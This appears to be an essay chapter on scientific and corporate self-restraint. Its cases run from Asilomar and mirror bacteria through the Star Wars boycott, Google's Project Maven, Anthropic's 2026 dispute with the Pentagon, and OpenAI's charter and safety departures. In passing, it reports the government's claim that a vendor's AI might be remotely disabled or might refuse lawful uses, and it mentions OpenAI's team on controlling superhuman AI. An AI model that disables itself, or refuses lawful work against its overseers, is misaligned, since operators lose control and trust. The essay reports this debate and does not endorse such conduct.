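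Leaving out weapons is harder to defend. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group had drafted a call for a treaty to prohibit genetically altered microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left it out of their statement. Baltimore explained that opinion was split, and that several people considered it a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. Berg's compromise, which the meeting adopted, stated that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available, but did not mention weapons.

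Countries had already signed such a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Baltimore seems to have learned only after the meeting, from an American arms control official, that it covered new kinds of weapon. The molecular biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped bring about President Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, could have told him, but he was not at Asilomar. In 1980 the treaty's members confirmed that it applied to recombinant DNA.

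A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped Soviet leaders, who were prepared to break a treaty they had signed. But it would have made it harder for biologists in any country to say that nobody had warned them how governments might use their work.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some proteins and lengths of DNA. These could make long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes do not fit them and break them down slowly. Mirror life would consist of organisms made entirely of such molecules. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. WHO's *Questions and answers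 on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) treats mirror organisms as a serious concern, but not mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

The risk comes from the same poor fit that makes mirror molecules useful. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Most existing antibiotics probably wouldn't work on them. People could make new ones, but could not treat every wild plant and animal.

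Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised this danger in 1992, but few biologists took it seriously. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then gave researchers a grant to design and build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million, while Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) puts it at $4 million. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who shared the grant, told The New York Times (2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life". Public funders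 in China, Germany and the European Union also supported related work.

The people who changed these researchers' minds mostly came from outside their field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, to study biological risks, including mirror life. The more he read about immunology and microbial growth, the more he worried. Over dinner in February 2022, he described his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted.

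From late 2023, a growing group of scientists treated the danger of mirror life as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. When Relman visited Glass early in 2024, Glass at first thought the danger couldn't be real. As they went through the arguments, he began to feel ill because he saw that much of his work over twenty years might be helping to cause a catastrophe. Adamala said she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks herself.

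In December 2024 the group, by then 38 scientists, published its warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first, but that they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges. They included organisms designed to die outside the laboratory, because someone could remove the safeguards. They asked funders not to support the goal of creating mirror organisms, and wanted steps to prevent the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but they did not want new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes.

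Several of the people who signed, including Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, had hoped to help build mirror cells. They went further than Berg and his colleagues, who had asked only for a delay. But they gave up a goal they thought was at least ten years away, while researchers in 1974 were ready to do the experiments at once.

### The response by late 2026

Some private funders have done what the scientists asked. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation says it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

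Scientific academies have mainly held discussions. The US National Academies ran a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that scientists behind the warning helped to found, and published the proceedings in 2026. The fund also provides staff for a working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that is drafting policy recommendations. So some of this activity comes from the people who raised the alarm, and it does not independently confirm that they were right.

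UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone furthest among international bodies by recommending a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In February 2026 WHO judged that mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits and pointed governments to its existing guidance on risky research, but did not call for a ban. That month an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly affirmed that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board advised countries to set up safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

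None of this is binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium even on research aimed directly at mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) put the technology ten to thirty years away and described the policy discussion as still emerging. The scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

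### Who objects, and to what

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He thinks it is too early for a broad moratorium on research that could have medical benefits. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he says that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and wouldn't survive well. Other critics point out that sugars called glycans already occur in both left- and right-handed forms and the immune system can recognise both.

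Adamala and her colleagues do not claim to know what would happen, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in their technical report. Scientists could reduce the uncertainty without building anything alive, by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. Fady's centre has listed low-risk experiments of this kind. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune defences is weaker.

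The sharpest practical dispute is over mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes because she thinks anyone who had one would be most of the way to making a mirror organism. Zhu wants to develop them because they might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a discussion among experts who also wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can replicate itself, so that rules against self-replicating systems would not stifle work on components.

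Hardly anyone in this debate defends making a mirror bacterium. Scientists agree most readily to give up work that none of them is doing, but they disagree about limits that would affect research already under way.

### What made stopping possible

Both fields were small. The eleven signatories in 1974 included the inventors of the technique and several of the people best placed to use it. Cobb stresses that even most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. But recombinant DNA research was growing fast, and Berg's shock at the requests for plasmids shows that a private understanding among friends would soon have failed. Mirror life involved even fewer people. *biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the 2024 warning, calls it a minor subfield without much funding.

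Having few funders also helped, though more clearly in the 1970s. NIH paid for much American biology, so it could turn the scientists' agreement into rules. Funders also have influence over mirror life, because building a mirror organism would take large investments. But public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded the earlier work on mirror life, while the clearest refusals so far have come from private American foundations. A government that wanted mirror life could still pay for it.

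Neither group had a product close to sale. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its rules. If the halt had come a few years later, some of the people asked to stop would have had investors to answer to. Mirror bacteria might one day manufacture drugs, but WHO notes that chemists may be able to make enough mirror molecules without them. Glass fears that companies will eventually have a commercial interest in mirror life. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a future drug company that promises to keep its mirror life contained and asks the public to trust it.

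Both warnings carried weight because they came from respected insiders. Berg could ask others to defer an experiment because he had already deferred his own, and it was hard to accuse Adamala or Glass of not understanding synthetic cells. But these insiders were not the first to see the danger. Berg needed a call from a younger colleague, and the mirror biologists needed prompting from Esvelt and a foundation that worried about catastrophes. The Purdue chemists were right to raise the question in 1992, but they won over no such insiders and changed very little. Self-restraint in a field therefore requires eminent scientists who will listen to outsiders and junior colleagues.

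All these scientists also had other work to do, which made it much easier to stop. Berg's led to a Nobel Prize. Glass can go on building ordinary synthetic cells, and chemists can go on making mirror molecules for drugs. But the permitted work in mirror biology also brings mirror bacteria closer. Researchers could respect the ban on making them for twenty years and still end up with nearly everything they would need to do it.

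The biologists also had the advantage that, unlike the physicists of 1940, they had not been convinced that a dangerous rival was ahead. In 1974 they were competing mainly for discoveries and credit, and a halt that applied to everyone left nobody behind. The argument for racing, that a rival's success would be worse than one's own, is especially weak for mirror life because an escaped mirror bacterium would be just as deadly whichever country had made it. Having a mirror bacterium would not protect a country against another country's, and Adamala and colleagues say that research on detection and defence does not require building any.

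Governments may disagree. A state might want mirror bacteria as a weapon, or believe that an enemy does, just as many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans wanted biological weapons. RAND, the research organisation where Ellsberg once worked, has been studying scenarios in which political tension leads to a new biological weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be enough, but react very differently once these scenarios are explained to them.

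## Star Wars research and Google's Project Maven: what collective refusal achieved

The biologists could stop their own experiments because nearly everyone able to do the work agreed. Scientists who object to a weapon can seldom count on such agreement, because a government wants the weapon and somebody else will usually take the job. In 1985 thousands of American physicists and engineers began refusing money for President Reagan's planned missile shield, and the research went on without them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees told their company to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and it agreed. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise less than seven years later.

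### Refusing Star Wars money

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to stop missiles. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors. Its critics called it Star Wars. In 1984 the Pentagon opened an office to bring in universities and small businesses. The office's director, James Ionson, said that "people go where the bucks are", according to *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the activist magazine Science for the People.

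In the summer of 1985, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell University and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from scientists who would refuse funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). No arms control group sponsored them. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

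The organisers thought SDI needed scientists' reputations as well as their work. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that Congress would see every application for funding as a scientific endorsement, whatever disclaimers came with it. Jonathan Glover makes the similar point that a scientist who takes a weapons job lends it some of his standing. This partly answers the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, since a less distinguished substitute could do the research but not supply the same prestige.

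By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including 57% of the faculty in the country's twenty top-ranked physics departments. The American total later passed 7,000, including 19 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry, and scientists abroad brought the overall total above 12,000. Support was weaker in engineering, which mattered because most SDI work was not basic physics.

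Petitions attract people who already agree with them, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed space weapons, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 randomly chosen physicists. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that the physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Many physicists who disliked SDI evidently did not object to colleagues studying it.

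A professor who signed the pledge could usually find another grant. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their money came from, so signing might have meant promising to resign. In 1986 more than 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Professors took some risk too. Donald Hicks, a Pentagon under-secretary, told senators that he did not much want to fund even basic research at places where someone spoke out against the department's aims.

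### The scientists who took it

Many researchers were interested in SDI money. Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported in November 1985. In the first months of 1986, the SDI office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund only a tenth of them. The Pentagon by then controlled 73% of federal research and development spending, so a scientist who refused all military money gave up the largest source of federal research funding.

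Some scientists believed in the project, and about ninety of them formed a committee to defend it. Their spokesman, Martin Hoffert of New York University, told a Senate subcommittee that it was unscientific to oppose the research so early. He also thought it made moral sense to protect people from nuclear attack. This moral argument is serious, since the existing policy was to threaten to kill millions of Soviet civilians in return for an attack. Critics replied that the shield would not work and that trying to build it would lead the Soviets to add missiles.

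Richard Ruquist, a physicist at a defence contractor, promoted Star Wars because he feared nuclear weapons and hoped it would eliminate them. In the summer of 1986 his own calculations persuaded him that such a defence would be inherently vulnerable. He kept working because he thought the research would continue for decades and posed no immediate danger. He later called staying "somewhat dishonest". He resigned in 1987, after the defence secretary announced plans for early deployment and the danger no longer seemed remote.

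Other scientists disliked SDI but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina said he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. At Cornell, some opponents wanted to ban SDI research from campus. They dropped the idea because, a university vice-president believed, they did not want political and moral tests to decide what a researcher could study.

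### What the boycott changed

The pledge did not cut off the supply of researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* quotes Ionson as saying that most of the signers worked in fields SDI did not need, and Gronlund conceded that many people were still willing to take part. SDI spending at universities, in 1982 dollars, rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, the first full year of the boycott, before falling to $101 million in 1987.

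The boycott may have lowered the quality of the recruits. Ionson had orders to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, but he later said that two second-rate scientists were as good as a first-rate one. General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, gave the clearest admission that the campaign had hurt the program. In 1985 he had dismissed the opponents as a few diehards. A year later he said they were "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side.

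The effect on Congress is harder to judge. Legislators tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan requested for 1988, and aides said the scientists' protests had helped. But Congress had trimmed the 1985 request before the pledge existed. The laboratory scientists' letter and a critical study by the American Physical Society in April 1987 also influenced the debate. The study concluded that researchers would need at least ten years just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide a defence.

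The United States never built Reagan's missile shield, and the government closed the SDI office in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The boycott probably made it easier for members of Congress to vote against a popular president's project, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome.

David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel, did not expect to stop the programme by himself. He argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew that it could not produce a trustworthy shield refused to work on it. Refusal never came close to that scale, and the Pentagon received ten proposals for every one it could fund. Public criticism by Parnas and other scientists probably hindered the programme more than the loss of their labour did.

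### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. The project's software picked out vehicles, people and other objects for them to examine. Google supplied some of that software under a contract that most of its employees learned about in early 2018.

That spring, staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed when newspapers printed the letter in April. About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and about a dozen employees resigned.

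Managers had told staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in their letter that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, because they thought Google had more of its users' trust to lose.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

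The Google staff succeeded with about 5% of their workforce, while the physicists failed to stop the research despite signing up most of their leading departments. This is partly because the physicists were asking a president to give up the centrepiece of his defence policy, while the Google staff were asking a company to give up a small contract. It was worth about $9 million at first, less than a hundredth of one percent of Google's revenue that year. Executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but Google stood to lose much more than that if its users or best engineers left.

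Skilled AI engineers were also scarce, and some could withhold work the company needed. Nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. A petition from easily replaced employees would have carried less weight.

The principles had some effect after the protest ended. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. But the principles still allowed a good deal of military work. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel. The contract barred both companies from denying those services to particular parts of the Israeli government, according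 to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

Project Maven continued after Google left, and the data company Palantir became its main software supplier. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the project, but it did not prevent the military from using AI to find targets. The staff had ended their own company's involvement, which did more to address concerns about complicity than concerns about drones.

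### The promise goes

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that companies were competing for AI leadership in a more complex world and that democracies should lead. They were using the race to justify dropping a promise that Google had made when its leaders felt less pressure to compete.

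Google could drop the promise so easily because no contract or law held it to the principles, and neither staff nor any outside body had to approve changes to them. Military AI had also become a large business, and Google's rivals were pursuing it. Managers had become less patient with protest too. In April 2024 Google fired about fifty employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. In May about 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not.

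A few months after Google changed its principles, around 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join a trade union, partly over military work. A union can at least continue after the initial enthusiasm fades. The Star Wars organisers had struggled to keep their campaign going because most scientists went back to their research once the excitement was over, and few people were willing to take over.

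### What refusal cost Anthropic

Early in 2026 the American government showed, through its treatment of Anthropic, how severely it could punish a company for refusing. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had never refused military work as such. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

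That autumn, defence officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

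Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under laws meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

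More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor for work with a federal agency. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Google had given up a few million dollars when it left Maven, and the government had not tried to stop Google's other customers from dealing with it.

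Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the measures for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules the designation and the wider bans unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |

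The government's main argument was about trust. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the military would depend on a "black box" made by a hostile company, which might alter or disable it during a war. He also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials telephoned for permission, which would have given a private company a say in military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a more moderate case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical technology should keep control over lawful military uses.

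Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found little evidence for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and its two limits were only written terms. Officials had worked with those limits for two years and praised Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, though she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

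The majority in Washington gave much more weight to the defence secretary's judgment. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down without warning and cause an operation to fail. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

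### Eight companies sign

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and he was right. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to provide AI or related technology for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

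Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, according to a BBC investigation cited in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026). This sounds similar to what Anthropic wanted, but much depends on who decides what is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used the AI and no power to veto those uses.

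Some staff had tried to prevent the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and eventually wrote to the chief executive. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then signed quietly. Dean and other AI researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A group of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Washington case, but their employers still signed the contracts.

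A Google director then quit in June over the Pentagon contracts, and Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that the director called the decision "unavoidable". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, left in October over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Her own project aimed to use AI to save electricity, but she had come to see it as "building the nice face of the devil". On a strict view of complicity, her causal contribution to any military operation was tiny, but she objected, as the Star Wars signers had, to lending respectability to the military work.

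Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and that her contract in principle barred her from ever criticising Google. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Breese reports that Liguori's case helped make Google reverse its policy of gagging former staff. The reversal is useful to future objectors, but it did not change the Pentagon contract.

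Google's staff had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018 because the contracts mattered more, competitors had already agreed, and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. Anthropic was like the lab that holds back while its rival races. If several suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace or punish them all. Each company might have promised to refuse if enough of the others did. But a company that expected its rivals to sign had good commercial reasons to sign first, and agreements between competitors can violate competition law.

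### The case for working with the military

People can have good reasons to take this work. A democracy needs to be able to defend itself, and its soldiers deserve good equipment. Software that identifies vehicles and people more accurately might keep a tired analyst from mistaking a family for a group of fighters, though it can also help an air force strike many more targets. Another argument, which Hans Bethe accepted after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, is that elected leaders should make these decisions. It applies to AI companies too, because voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president.

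China is also a more substantial rival than the one in some earlier races. Its government has openly planned for years to use AI in its armed forces, so an American engineer who worries about falling behind is responding to real competition. That competition supports building some military AI, but it does not require a supplier to agree to every lawful use. Turner holds that companies can work with Western democracies to compete with China without giving in to every demand Trump makes.

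Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It objected to the phrase "all lawful uses". As Amodei argued about surveillance, lawfulness is a limited safeguard when a technology is new, because legislators may take years to decide what to forbid.

A conscientious engineer might still stay to make military systems safer. Whether that justifies staying depends on how much influence she has. Someone who can test a targeting system and delay its release may do more good by staying than by leaving the work to a less careful replacement. If Kirsch is right that Google cannot see or veto what the Pentagon does with its models, few people at Google have that much influence.

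## OpenAI: a charter against racing, and the staff who worked under it

OpenAI, another of the Pentagon's suppliers, was a small non-profit laboratory in 2018, when it promised in writing to stop competing if a careful rival was about to build advanced AI first. In 2023 its staff forced out most of its board in less than a week. But staff who objected to its handling of safety have often spoken out only after leaving or anonymously.

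### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets out how the company means to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company feared that the last stage of this work might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

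This is a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or act if a stated condition is met. It fits race logic, which gives little reason to beat an equally careful rival. But the Charter also argues for competing, saying that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A researcher who worried about a race could therefore join OpenAI, help it go faster, and trust it to stop if a careful rival pulled ahead. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns among the arrangements that gave the company good incentives.

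OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. To do so, it would have to conclude that a rival was ahead, shared its values, and would probably succeed soon. A plausible candidate has existed since 2021, when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a number of people there talked of machines smarter than most humans arriving within a few years. But the clause requires a forecast about one rival rather than the whole field, and a company a few months behind that rival can nearly always believe it will catch up.

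The Charter does not specify who decides whether the condition has been met. In 2018 the obvious judge was the non-profit's board, which controlled the laboratory and could dismiss its chief executive. But the directors could not have assisted a rival without researchers willing to share their work with it. After OpenAI began raising money from investors in 2019, both staff and investors had a financial interest in winning.

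In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive, published a new set of principles that leaves out the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the old clause in that it does not require a rival to be ahead, but it does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman also writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he does not mention the old promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not openly withdrawn it.

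### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board removed Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, was one of the four directors behind the decision. He had compiled 70 pages of internal messages that he believed showed Altman misleading the board about safety procedures, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. The directors did not show this evidence to the staff.

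Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. Staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal. By Wednesday Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

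The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to close in early December, that nobody had yet wired the money, and that the deal had almost no chance without Altman. Thrive was still going ahead, but only because it assumed he would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The journalist Casey Newton later argued, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, that the staff had chosen a conventional start-up whose shares would be worth millions to them. Fortune's writer had also heard that an unnamed venture firm helped draft the letter.

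The letter is mostly angry. The signers complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, and that they had replaced Mira Murati, their own choice of interim chief executive, within two days. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Even a person with no shares could have been angry, because employees had suddenly lost a leader most of them trusted and nobody would tell them why.

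Loyalty explains Sutskever's signature better than money does. He had helped remove Altman, but he signed a letter condemning that decision and said he wanted the team back together. Many of his colleagues posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media that week.

The signers also accused the board of lacking care for "our mission". Someone who believed this team was the best one to build AGI could honestly think that saving the team would save the mission. But the signers also objected to the directors telling managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The Charter supports the directors on this point, since it says OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve safe and beneficial AGI. And the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, an ordinary company that had not promised to step aside for anyone.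 Those who signed for the sake of the mission were probably thinking more of their colleagues than of the Charter's terms.

We can't tell from the number of signatures which motive mattered most, because money, anger, loyalty and belief in the mission were all reasons to sign. Signing also carried very little risk. The letter warned only that the staff "may choose to resign", and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce competing to hire them. Once several hundred people had signed, not signing was probably riskier, especially if Altman returned. The threat was particularly attractive to people who wanted to sell their shares, but only if it worked, because Thrive would have had little left to buy if they had all left for Microsoft.

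The board's stated complaint was about candour, and it did not claim to be slowing a race. But the episode showed that a board could not count on its legal powers if the staff opposed it. If the directors had declared that a safer rival was about to succeed and told everyone to help it, they would also have threatened the share sale and broken up the team. OpenAI's staff had the kind of power that Haydn Belfield urged scientists not to give up, and they used it to restore a chief executive who wanted to press on.

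### The safety staff who left

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to the New Yorker investigation, the team received far less, and OpenAI dissolved it before it finished its work.

Saunders left early in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April. Sutskever and Leike followed in May, when Fortune (2024) asked whether the safety team was being depleted. Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. He attributed the departures to a chilling effect on publishing research about risks and to the loss of the safety-minded directors after November 2023.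 Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, resigned in October. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he too cited growing limits on what he could publish.

These departures are informative to outsiders because the people who left had unusually strong reasons to stay. Lawfare describes OpenAI as arguably one of the best places to work for a researcher who is seriously worried about AI, so the 2023 dispute is harder to dismiss as office politics when such people give up on the company. But people can leave for several reasons at once, and some who left OpenAI stayed in the race. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own AI company.

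Saunders writes that while he worked at OpenAI, he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist. He eventually left, as Joseph Rotblat had, but unlike Rotblat he could explain why in public, and several of his colleagues left too.

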